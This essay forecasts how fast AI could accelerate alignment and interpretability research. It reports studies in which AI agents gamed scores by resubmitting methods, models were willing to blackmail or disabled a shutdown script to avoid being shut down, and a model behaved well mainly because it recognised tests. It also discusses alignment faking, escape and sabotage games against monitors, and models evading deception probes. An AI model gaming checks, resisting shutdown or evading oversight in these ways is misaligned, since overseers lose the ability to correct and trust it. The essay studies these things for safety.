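The deadline is July 2027, so OpenAI hasn't formally missed it. But missing it wouldn't show whether four years of the planned effort would have been enough, because OpenAI stopped that effort after less than a year. OpenAI also didn't give a probability of reaching its goal, so nobody can score the goal as a forecast.

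### What would count as a solution

Estimates of how long alignment will take range from months to never, partly because people mean different things by solving it. Leike thinks aligning a superintelligence directly might be extremely difficult, but he argues that people only need to build a model that is as good as they are at alignment research and that they trust more than themselves to do it. Other researchers work on known faults in current models, such as lying under pressure. The same person could expect AI to fix a particular fault within days, expect a trustworthy automated researcher within a few years, and doubt that anyone will ever align a superintelligence.

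Nobody knows how hard alignment is, either. In March 2023 Anthropic described three scenarios, without claiming to know which was true. In the optimistic one, existing training methods are already mostly enough. In the intermediate one, alignment takes a great deal of science and engineering, but people can do it in time. In the pessimistic one, nobody can control an AI much smarter than people.

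Chris Olah, one of Anthropic's founders, later proposed a similar scale, on which alignment might be about as hard as building the steam engine, the Apollo programme, or P versus NP, a question about the limits of computation that has been open since 1971. Evan Hubinger, who also works at Anthropic, writes in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025) that there is still a good chance that it is as hard as Apollo. He is somewhat sceptical that it is as hard as P versus NP, but thinks it could be close.

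How much faster research would help depends on how hard alignment is. Suppose a forecaster gives a 40% chance that alignment takes six months at today's pace, a 40% chance that it takes ten years, and a 20% chance that it is impossible. The chance of a solution within two years is then 40%. If AI made research ten times as fast, the chance would rise to 80%, but no speed-up could raise it further.

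### Open conjectures as a comparison

Mathematicians have often worked on problems without knowing how hard they were, so the time they took to solve famous conjectures is one possible reference class.

| Problem | Posed | Solved | Years waited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fermat's Last Theorem | 1637 | 1994 | 357 |
| Catalan's conjecture | 1844 | 2002 | 158 |
| Four colour theorem | 1852 | 1976 | 124 |
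| Poincaré conjecture | 1904 | 2003 | 99 |
| Bieberbach conjecture | 1916 | 1984 | 68 |
| Mordell conjecture | 1922 | 1983 | 61 |
| Weil conjectures | 1949 | 1974 | 25 |
| Goldbach's conjecture | 1742 | open | 284 so far |
| Riemann hypothesis | 1859 | open | 167 so far |
| P versus NP | 1971 | open | 55 so far |

Suppose mathematicians have the same chance of solving any of these problems in any year. The best estimate of that chance is the number of problems solved divided by the total years all the problems have gone unsolved, including the years so far for those still open. That is 7/1,398, or 0.5% a year. The median wait is then about 138 years, and the 90% range is about 10 to 600 years.

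If alignment were like this, the date would depend almost entirely on how much AI speeds up research.

| Speed of research | Median wait | Chance of a solution within four years |
|---|---|---|
| As in the past | 138 years | 2% |
| 10 times as fast | 14 years | 18% |
| 100 times as fast | 17 months | 87% |
| 1,000 times as fast | 7 weeks | Over 99.9% |

The comparison probably exaggerates how long alignment would take. These conjectures are famous partly because they stayed open so long, and a list that included every conjecture settled within a week would have a far shorter median. A partial proof also doesn't settle a conjecture, whereas an alignment method that only works on the next model could still be very useful if it helps people align the one after that.

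In other ways alignment may be harder than proving a conjecture. Models keep becoming more capable while people work on aligning them, whereas a conjecture stays the same. Mathematicians also know exactly what they have to prove, and can usually tell whether a proof is right. Even so, Alfred Kempe's proof of the four colour theorem was accepted for eleven years before Percy Heawood found the mistake in 1890. A similar mistake about a superintelligence could be fatal.

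So we can infer very little about alignment from the 138 years. But the comparison does give us a reason to expect a long tail in how long alignment could take, since even very able people sometimes work on a problem for generations without knowing whether they are close.

### When nobody can check the answer

In *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and two colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute argue that automated alignment research could lead people to believe a dangerous AI is safe, even if no AI is trying to sabotage the research. They distinguish crisp tasks, where experts can agree on whether an answer is right, from fuzzy ones, where they often can't. Writing code for an experiment is a crisp task, but people may be consistently bad at judging what the results show about a much more capable model, which is a fuzzy task.

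Other sciences have recovered from serious errors of judgement. Most nineteenth-century physicists believed that light travelled through an invisible medium called the aether, until an experiment by Michelson and Morley in 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905 led them to drop the idea. Alignment researchers may have less time to correct a mistake, because a company might release an AI that it wrongly believes is safe.

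Bowkis and colleagues expect errors in AI-written research to be harder to find than errors in human research. Developers train AI on people's approval, so the mistakes that remain tend to be ones people miss. AI may also make mistakes that no person would think to check for. For example, an AI might put a test for deceptive behaviour in a file called "scheming_test.py", a name that would reveal the test to the model.

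Errors can also be correlated, especially if copies of one model do all the research. Suppose three studies suggest that a model is safe, and each has a 10% chance of being wrong. If their errors are independent, the chance that all three are wrong is 0.1%. But if half of each study's risk comes from one assumption they share, the chance is about 5%.

Faster research leads reviewers to approve a flawed solution sooner. If they approve one in every fifty flawed solutions, and human researchers propose ten flawed solutions a year, reviewers will approve a flawed one about every five years. If automated researchers propose a thousand a year, that will happen about every 18 days. Forecasters should therefore distinguish the date when someone solves alignment from the date when people believe someone has.

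A misaligned AI could also do poor work on purpose, a possibility that Bowkis and colleagues set aside. People might then see slow progress and conclude that alignment is very hard, or see apparent success and stop too early.

### An experiment with a clear score

AI already does some alignment research well. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) asked Claude Opus 4.8 to reduce ten faults in small open models, including deception, flattery and inventing facts. For each fault, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read the literature, proposed training methods, tested each one with about 30 minutes of training on one chip, and shared their results.

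The agents tried to raise the model's scores on three to five tests of each fault. A method that raised a score from 40% to 70% closed half the gap to a perfect score. The researchers combined these fractions across tests with a geometric mean, so a method that made no progress on one test got zero overall. They also disqualified methods that significantly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

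The agents made progress on all ten faults. Their top methods also improved results on a test the agents had never seen. The methods chosen for further testing worked on models up to 4.7 times as large, and they improved almost every result in an automated audit designed to provoke bad behaviour over several turns of conversation.

Twenty-eight experienced safety researchers contributed 30 ideas for seven of the ten faults, with up to eight hours for each idea. The best AI method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. But Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, because the people couldn't test and improve their ideas. On three of the seven faults, no human idea both scored above zero and left the model's other abilities intact, so the AI had little to beat. On the other four, the AI took an average of 8.6 hours to beat the best human idea.

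The AI also had many more chances to score well by luck. Its result for each fault was the best of roughly 150 attempts, while the human result was the best of about four ideas. If the scores differed only by random noise, the best of 150 would be about 2.6 standard deviations above average, and the best of four only about one.

Chen and colleagues found their agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%), mostly by resubmitting the same method to get a higher score by chance. None of these attempts became a reported result, but the researchers warn that the agents weren't trying very hard to avoid detection.

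In another test, Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours training an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. The trained model scored 65% on an automated audit of the ten faults, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. This is encouraging for plans in which each AI helps align a stronger one. But Sonnet 5 had been optimising for that audit, and the score doesn't cover faults the audit doesn't test for.

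Success on a test doesn't always carry over to other models. In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), AI agents looked for ways to train a strong model with only a weaker model's supervision. They closed 97% of the gap to a model trained on correct answers, but their method gave no statistically significant improvement on Claude Sonnet 4 in Anthropic's own training system. Chen and colleagues also narrowed their claim after publishing a first version titled *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, dropping "reliably" and limiting the title to "well-characterized" failures.

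### An experiment without one

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues gave agents the main question from each of two unpublished AI papers. One paper was about controlling the personas of language models, which is close to alignment research. The other was about detecting when a model for tabular data is given data unlike what it was designed for. The agents had six days, $3,000 of AI use and access to chips for experiments. Researchers who had worked on the original papers then graded the results as if they were submissions to a leading conference.

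They rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments, and their first ideas resembled the researchers' own. But they dropped promising ideas after small, weak tests. One planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. AI reviewers kept finding serious flaws in the drafts, and the agents responded by adding caveats instead of starting again. Both agents left more than half of their AI budget unspent.

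Two rejections are weak evidence of how often agents would succeed. Before the experiment, twelve of the study's collaborators gave a median estimate of 30% for the chance that a paper would earn at least a weak acceptance. If each paper had that chance, both would be rejected about half the time. The graders also knew that AI had written the papers, and Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that some of the team are known for doubting that a runaway intelligence explosion is imminent. The team repeated one task with GPT-5.6 Sol and saw similar failures.

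The main agents in both studies ran on Claude Opus 4.8, so a difference in the underlying model can't explain the contrast.

| | Chen and colleagues | Kirgis and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Raise scores on chosen tests | Answer an open question |
| Feedback | A score for each method | Criticism of a draft |
| Attempts | About 150 for each fault | One paper for each question |
| Choice of what to measure | Made by people | Left to the agents |
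| Result | Improvement on all ten faults | Both papers rejected |

An agent that can score its attempts can make up for poor judgement by trying many things. In the open-ended task, the agent had to decide which evidence would answer the question and when to abandon an approach. Leike wrote in April 2026 that most alignment research is "not very crisp" and takes research taste to evaluate. If so, the study by Kirgis and colleagues is probably a better guide to the hard part of alignment than the one by Chen and colleagues, which is more useful for estimating how quickly AI could fix a problem once people can measure it.

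### Research that has to happen in order

Even with a good measure, some experiments may take too long for AI to try many ideas. Five agents working in parallel need 30 rounds to make 150 attempts. At half an hour per round, that is 15 hours of training. Chen and colleagues point out that harder failures might appear only after an AI has worked on its own for days. If each attempt took three days, the same 30 rounds would take three months.

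A company could run all 150 attempts at once and finish in three days, but then no attempt could build on another. When Chen and colleagues stopped the agents from reading each other's results, the agents closed 17.1% of the gap on flattery, down from 23.3%. The researchers ran each version only once, so the exact size of the drop is unreliable.

Developers can test a new capability, for example by checking whether a program runs, much sooner than they can test alignment. Chen and colleagues therefore worry that alignment may improve more slowly than capability, even if AI automates both. They suggest training an AI to predict which experiments will work, so that researchers run fewer long ones.

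### The disagreement between Leike and Hubinger

Leike is optimistic because alignment has recently improved along with capability. Anthropic measures alignment by having one AI try to provoke bad behaviour from another, and he reports large gains over six months of 2025. In tests that year, some models had been willing to blackmail people to avoid being shut down. Anthropic added some training data aimed at this behaviour, and the behaviour almost disappeared from Claude Sonnet 4.5 onwards.

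He admits that this was alignment "on easy mode", because people can still understand what the models do. His team also spent much of 2025 working on hard fuzzy tasks and made little progress. But he thinks a human-level automated researcher is close, and that people will be able to follow its work because alignment research is their own field.

Leike also reports an informal poll from around November 2025, in which Anthropic's alignment managers said they would give up 10–25% of their staff to keep their AI tools. If they cared only about output, the tools were making the remaining staff at least 1.1 to 1.3 times as productive. This gain is useful but far smaller than the tenfold or hundredfold speed-up that would bring a very hard problem within reach.

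How much AI could speed up research depends on how much of the work requires judgement. Leike says that decisions based on taste take up only a very small fraction of his team's time. If the fraction were 5%, automating everything else could make research up to 20 times as fast. A commenter on his post objects that almost every task involves judgement, including deciding what to plot and which results to look into. If half the work needed a person's judgement, research could become at most twice as fast.

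Hubinger agrees that current models are fairly well aligned. He doesn't think this is much evidence about the hard problems, because the misaligned models found so far were easy to catch. He is still most worried about AI trained to pursue long-term goals in the real world, such as running a company. Such training might reward gaining power, and an AI with its own goals might then pretend to be aligned so that its developers don't change those goals. In early 2024 he put the chance that this would cause a catastrophic problem at 20–25%. He thinks developers have hardly begun the kind of training that would test this concern.

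Hubinger supports automating alignment research, but doubts that it will remove the need for people to work on the hard problems. Developers have to align the automated researcher too, and that might require solving some of those problems first. He and Leike therefore disagree mainly about whether a trustworthy automated researcher will arrive before the hard problems do. The improvements of 2025 reassured Leike, who had been getting nervous earlier that year. They don't settle the disagreement, because they concern faults that people can detect, and Hubinger also expects developers to cope with those.

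In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (April 2025), Joe Carlsmith suggested that companies first automate research that experiments can check, then use the results to help with conceptual questions. His summary was that "we have a real shot" but "there are a lot of ways we can fail". Scott Alexander wrote on Astral Codex Ten that, in the scenario he considers most likely, automated alignment researchers match the best human researchers in the early 2030s. He says he is probably more optimistic than most experts because he doesn't understand the methods well enough to see their flaws.

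### Trends in oversight

Some researchers have tried to make alignment more predictable by measuring how well weaker AI can supervise stronger AI. They call this kind of supervision scalable oversight. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) had models play four games in which one model, the Guard, tried to catch or stop another, called Houdini. They gave each model an Elo rating in each role, then looked at how the ratings changed with general ability.

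They also estimated the chance of successfully overseeing a model 400 Elo points stronger than the original Guard, allowing for intermediate steps in which each newly checked model becomes the next Guard.

| Game | What happens as models become more capable | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate (a judge decides which of two AIs is right) | Guards improve, Houdinis hardly change | 51.7% |
| Mafia (players look for a hidden enemy) | Both improve, Guards faster | 13.5% |
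| Backdoor code (a reviewer looks for hidden sabotage) | Both improve, Houdinis faster | 10.0% |
| Wargames (a monitor tries to stop an AI from escaping) | Guards improve, Houdinis hardly change | 9.4% |

To see how the steps work, suppose that general ability helps both roles equally, and that a Guard has an advantage of b Elo points over a Houdini of the same ability. With n equal steps across a gap of 400 points, the chance that every step succeeds is

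[1/(1 + 10^((400/n − b)/400))]^n.

| Guard's advantage (b) | One step | Two steps | Four steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9% | 6% | 2% |
| 400 | 50% | 58% | 52% |
| 800 | 91% | 94% | 93% |

Smaller steps make each check easier but add chances to fail. In this example, a large advantage for the Guard helps far more than choosing the best number of steps. Results differ widely across the four games, so a forecaster would need to know which one real oversight most resembles.

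The games are also much simpler than the real problem. In the debate game, the two AIs always argue against each other, although capable AIs might cooperate to deceive the judge. The hidden sabotage is often obvious to a person, and role-playing an escape is quite different from carrying one out. Ordinary scaling laws, which predict how a model's performance improves with more computing power, have held while models grew about a million times larger. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that even these laws may break down beyond the range observed so far, and Engels and colleagues have far less data.

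Their results also don't give a date, because they relate the chance of success to a gap in ability. A forecaster would still need to predict how large that gap will be and when it will appear. Because the researchers told the Houdini models to misbehave, the games can't measure how often training will produce an AI inclined to do so.

Lifland and his coauthors ran into that last problem when they wrote AI 2027. He told AXRP that an AI's goals are "just very hard to predict". The team listed several possibilities and chose one for the story, in which the AIs come to value things like power and resources for their own sake. Lifland recalled giving that possibility a probability of perhaps 10% or 20%.

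His simple model of alignment has a related weakness. Companies could report the share of computing power they spend on alignment, but there is no agreed way to score the quality of their decisions. There are also no past attempts to align a superintelligence from which to estimate how much either factor matters.

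## How fast AI could make models interpretable

If researchers could read an AI's goals from its internal workings, they wouldn't have to guess them from its training. On Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander expects automated alignment researchers to work on this early. In the scenario he considers most likely, they never fully explain how models work, but they build very good probes, which detect signs of deception in a model's internal activity. Companies train some models against the probes, and some of those models learn to hide their scheming in new ways. The probes eventually become good enough to catch them, partly through luck, but he says the models could also keep evading detection.

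### Work that suits AI

Interpretability may be easier to forecast than the rest of alignment because experiments can settle many of its claims without anyone first deciding what goals an AI should have. Amodei's *The Urgency of Interpretability* describes how a model answers when asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. An internal pattern for Dallas triggers one for Texas, and Texas and "capital" together trigger Austin. If that explanation is right, replacing the Texas pattern with one for California should change the answer to Sacramento. Researchers can run such a test thousands of times on identical copies of a model, which neuroscientists can't do with a brain.

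Much of the work also consists of small, similar tasks. Anthropic found over 30 million of these patterns, called features, in its model Claude 3 Sonnet, and it uses AI to label features. Labeling them all at a minute each would take a person 250 working years. A thousand copies of an AI working around the clock at the same pace would take three weeks. Amodei thinks that even a small model may contain a billion concepts. Labeling those would take the thousand copies almost two years.

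But a test can be objective and still measure the wrong thing. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind point out that a standard way of scoring features weights them all equally, however often the model uses each one. Suppose 990 of 1,000 features have a clear meaning, and the other ten account for half of the model's activity. The average score would be 99%, but half of the activity would be unexplained. Automated researchers working to raise that score would have little reason to study those ten features.

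### What would count as solved

Some people would call interpretability solved if researchers could reliably detect deception, even without knowing how the model produces it. The simplest detector is a linear probe, which multiplies each number in the model's internal activity by a weight and adds up the results. Researchers set the weights using labelled examples, and a high total triggers an alarm.

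A probe has to make very few mistakes to be useful on its own. Suppose one in 10,000 of a model's actions is deceptive, and a probe catches 95% of those but flags 1% of the honest ones. Over a million actions, it would raise about 10,100 alarms, only 95 of them real.

Others want to explain how a model produces a particular behaviour. Researchers traced how GPT-2, a small model from 2019, completes "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". *Martian Interpretability Challenge*, written by an interpretability company, notes that the explanation covers a narrow sentence template and doesn't extend to how the model works out what pronouns refer to in realistic text.

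Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* lists several obstacles to the most ambitious goal, reverse-engineering a whole model. Models represent more concepts than they have neurons, so most neurons respond to a mix of unrelated things. When researchers switch off one part of a model, other parts may compensate, which hides what the first part was doing. Current models also write long chains of reasoning and use tools, so researchers have to explain far more than how a model picks one word.

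A short explanation of a whole model might not exist. AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* argues that if a paragraph could describe a model's behaviour, nobody would have needed such a large model. A summary also leaves out rare cases, which matter most for safety. This is a good argument against expecting one simple explanation, but it doesn't rule out a very long one that AI could search on people's behalf.

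OpenAI has tried to make the problem easier by training models with far fewer connections. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* reports that people can draw some of the resulting mechanisms in full on a whiteboard. But these models are so expensive to train and run that OpenAI is unlikely ever to build its leading models this way. It hopes instead to produce one fully interpretable model of moderate size, perhaps as capable as GPT-3, which came out in 2020.

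### Anthropic's 2027 goal

In April 2025 Amodei wrote that Anthropic aimed for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. That deadline is less than three months away if it means the start of 2027, or about fifteen months away if it means the end.

He had some evidence that the goal was realistic. In one exercise, a team at Anthropic deliberately gave a model a fault, such as a tendency to exploit loopholes, and asked other teams to find it. Several did, some with the help of interpretability tools. This shows that the tools can help find a problem, but doesn't establish that they can find most problems.

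Amodei doesn't define "most" or "reliably", and nobody can count a model's undiscovered problems. Researchers can estimate a method's detection rate by planting problems in a model. If the method found five out of five, they could be about 95% confident that it finds more than half of all problems of that kind. For them to be equally confident that it finds more than 95%, it would have to find 59 out of 59. But problems that arise by accident in training might be harder to find than planted ones.

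By late 2025, Google DeepMind thought most existing techniques worked poorly on the behaviour that matters most in current models. If "most model problems" includes that behaviour, Anthropic will probably miss its goal.

Amodei also said, more cautiously, that he would "bet strongly" on interpretability becoming a reliable way to diagnose problems even in very advanced AI within five to ten years (between 2030 and 2035), if progress continued on its trajectory. But he thought AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive in 2026 or 2027, so by his own estimates the diagnostic tool could easily come years too late.

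If AI did 80% of the remaining work ten times as fast and people did the rest at their old pace, a wait of five to ten years would shrink to about 1.4 to 2.8 years. If people still had to do half the work, it would take about 2.8 to 5.5 years. The estimate therefore depends heavily on how much of interpretability is labelling features and running tests, and how much is deciding what to look for.

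Eric Ho runs Goodfire, a company that builds interpretability tools. In Sequoia Capital's *Mapping the Mind of a Neural Net*, he predicts that researchers will fully decode neural networks by 2028. His claim is much bolder than Amodei's, and he has a commercial interest in people believing it.

### What prediction markets measure

Manifold, a site where people mostly bet play money, has several markets on interpretability, but we can't learn from any of them when researchers will be able to detect deception.

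In Manifold's *By the end of 2026, will we have transparency into any useful*, traders bet on whether anyone will find a pattern inside a language model that AI researchers and cognitive scientists wouldn't have recognised in 2006. Yudkowsky created the market and decides the result on his own judgement, so he sold his shares to avoid a conflict of interest. Learning how a model manages to talk like a person would count, but finding that it stores the Eiffel Tower's map coordinates would not, because programmers already used coordinates in 2006.

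The Manifold market's price was 26% when it had 789 traders and 11% when it had 802. Neither price is dated, so the current one may differ. A low price isn't necessarily a bad sign for safety, because the market would resolve to no even if researchers learned to catch every lie a model tells, as long as they did it with ideas that were already familiar in 2006.

The price of Manifold's *What percentage of mechanistic interpretability is solved for GPT-2?* is hard to interpret because the market can never resolve to no. It stays open until researchers broadly agree that they fully understand GPT-2, and then resolves to yes. An undated price of 33%, from eight traders, could mean that they doubt this will ever happen. But traders who wanted a return of 5% a year would also pay 33% if they were certain of success in about 23 years.

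Manifold's *By 2025, percent of 200 Concrete Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability solved?* (2023) produced an answer of 14%, but the market counted every problem on which anyone had published work, solved or not. That count rose from 12 problems in July 2023 to about 28 at the start of 2025. Metaculus' *How many e-prints on AI Safety, Interpretability or Explainability will be published* also measures activity. An old median forecast was about 6,970 papers for 2021 to 2026. Automated researchers could write that many papers in a week without making any model easier to understand.

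A better prediction market would also need rules for whether work done by AI counts, and under what circumstances. If a misaligned superintelligence took over and then figured out exactly how language models work, interpretability would be solved, but too late to help anyone.

### Why Google DeepMind lowered its ambitions

Until 2025, many researchers hoped sparse autoencoders would make models interpretable. A sparse autoencoder is a second neural network that learns to rewrite a model's internal activity as a combination of a few features from a very large dictionary, losing as little information as possible. Researchers hoped each feature would match a concept a person could name.

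Smith and colleagues tested whether those features were useful for recognising when a user wants help with something harmful. They trained detectors on about 4,000 requests to one of Google's Gemma models. Some of the requests included jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting a model to ignore its safety training. They tested the detectors on 3,850 requests from other sources, with jailbreaks that weren't in the training data. They expected a detector using only a few clear concepts to work better on new requests, because it would be less likely to have learned accidental details of the training examples.

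Instead, linear probes, which use all of the model's activity and no dictionary, were almost perfect even on the new requests. A detector that used a single feature couldn't even fit the training examples. One that used about 20 features could, but it did distinctly worse than the linear probe on new requests. Retraining the autoencoder on conversations closed only about half of the gap. A linear probe also did worse on the autoencoder's reconstruction than on the original activity, which suggests that the autoencoder had lost useful information.

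The features did help the team notice flaws in their data, such as harmful and harmless requests ending in brackets at different rates. But *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) found that simpler methods could do that kind of job about as well. Google DeepMind gave autoencoder research a lower priority, though it kept the technique for exploring models when researchers don't yet know what they are looking for.

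Later in 2025 the team stopped aiming to reverse-engineer whole models. Nanda (2025), who leads the team, explains in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* that it now chooses problems that matter for safety and tests its methods on measurable tasks. In his introduction to an interview with Nanda, Robert Wiblin reports that Nanda thinks the most ambitious vision of the field is probably dead, but Google DeepMind says that reverse-engineering might still work with more time and investment.

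This makes full understanding by 2028 look less likely, but it is less of a problem for detecting deception. The linear probes worked very well, although they were detecting users' harmful requests, which are probably easier to recognise than a plan that a model is trying to hide.

Google DeepMind's favourite example comes from Anthropic's alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the rate of bad behaviour fell to 0%. But the model had become much better at recognising tests and behaving well in them. Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic compared the model's internal activity on two contrasting prompts, used the difference to find a pattern linked to recognising tests, and subtracted that pattern while the model ran. Bad behaviour then appeared about 8% of the time. Since this only partly stopped the model from recognising tests, the true rate could be higher. Some of the improvement that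 reassured Leike in 2025 may therefore have come from the model recognising the tests.

The team found the problem with only a partial understanding of the model. It began by asking what would happen if the model thought it was in real use, rather than by trying to raise a score. Google DeepMind partly credits the team's research taste for its success. The agents in the experiment by Kirgis and colleagues lacked this skill. Google DeepMind says agents can already carry out some interpretability investigations, but the hardest part to automate may be noticing that a perfect test result looks suspicious.

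*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* criticises judging interpretability by whether it improves a chosen score. The critique matters more if AI does the research, because AI can find ways to raise a score without understanding anything. Google DeepMind warns that a lie detector could do very well on a test by catching only models that think something like "I should lie now", and then miss a model that lies strategically.

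Anthropic has continued to look for structure that people can read. In July 2026 it published a paper on verbalizable representations, the parts of a model's internal activity that the model can put into words. American Banker's *What Anthropic's latest Claude research means for banks* calls this "J-space research" and describes it as progress on interpretability and on controlling hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact). This gives some reason for optimism about reading what a model is thinking. How much it helps catch deception depends largely on whether a model could scheme in activity that it can't put into words.

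### When models become harder to read

Interpretability can get worse, and forecasters have to allow for that. Today's models usually reason in words before they act, and reading those words is often the easiest way to find out why a model did something. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning had become less useful for monitoring.

Google DeepMind investigated why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down. The model's written reasoning suggested that it was confused about whether to finish its task or allow the shutdown. When the researchers made clear in the prompt that shutdown took priority, it always complied. They didn't need to look inside the model, but they would have needed much slower methods if its reasoning had been misleading or unreadable.

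Better probes can compensate for a loss like this, but they have to improve a lot. Suppose people catch 80% of problems by reading a model's reasoning, and probes independently catch 50%. Together they miss 0.2 × 0.5 = 10%. If reading the reasoning then catches only 40%, they miss 0.6 × 0.5 = 30%. To get back to 10%, the probes would have to catch 83%.

The decline could go further if companies train models to reason in a form that people can't follow. Traders on Manifold have bet on whether a company will do this with a state-of-the-art model by the end of 2030. One of them argued that models already use similar internal features for different languages, so good interpretability tools might also translate the new form. People would then need those tools to read a model's reasoning.

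New models can also break methods that worked on old ones. Suppose that between releases, researchers learn to detect a fraction a of the problems they couldn't detect before, and each new release makes a fraction b of the detectable problems undetectable again. Just before each release, the share they can detect settles at

a/(a + b − ab).

In the table, *a* starts at 30%. If AI does three times as much research between releases, *a* rises to 1 − 0.7³ ≈ 66%.

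| Research between releases | Each release undoes 20% | Each release undoes 50% |
|---|---|---|
| As before | 68% | 46% |
| Three times as much | 91% | 79% |

As with alignment research in general, a speed-up that applies equally to everything doesn't help. If AI makes interpretability research three times as fast but also makes new models arrive three times as often, the amount of research between releases doesn't change, and the share stays at the value in the top row.

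### A time horizon for interpretability

Forecasters can use the time horizon to compare the capabilities of models released years apart on one scale. No existing measure of interpretability allows the same comparison. The 30 million features found in Claude 3 Sonnet are at most 3% of the billion concepts that Amodei thinks even a small model may contain, but nobody knows the total or how many of the concepts matter for safety.

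Researchers also measure how well a sparse autoencoder reconstructs a model's activity. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* warns that this may be a poor guide to whether the autoencoder is useful. *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* explains why a related score can't be compared across models. The score measures how much a model's predictions change when researchers replace part of the model with their simplified version. Destroying 95% of GPT-2's internal mechanisms might change its predictions a lot, but GPT-4 might still get most common words roughly right after losing the same share. The same score could therefore mean that researchers understand much less of GPT-4 than of GPT-2.

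A better measure could copy METR's approach. Researchers would plant hidden goals and other problems in many models and record how long skilled people take to find each one. They would then score an automated method by how long people take to find the problems that it finds half the time. A goal that takes people two hours to find in a small model might take them two weeks in a large one, so the score would account for how much harder it is to find problems in some models.

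The test would have to include models with no planted problem, or a method could score well by flagging every model. Researchers would also need to run it with and without access to the models' internal workings. Otherwise, a rising score might only show that AI had become better at questioning the models. Researchers should also train some of the models to evade the methods, since a deceptive AI might try to do the same.

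Researchers could find a trend without waiting years by trying old and new methods on existing models. Extrapolating that trend and comparing it with the growth of AI capabilities would be a much better basis for judging Amodei's goal than any of the current markets.

But METR's measure became unreliable above 16 hours because its tasks were too short, and this one would similarly stop working once models could hide things that no skilled person can find, because there would be no human times to compare with. Researchers could still plant problems and count how many their methods find, but they couldn't be sure that a superintelligence would hide its goals the same way as models trained to hide theirs.
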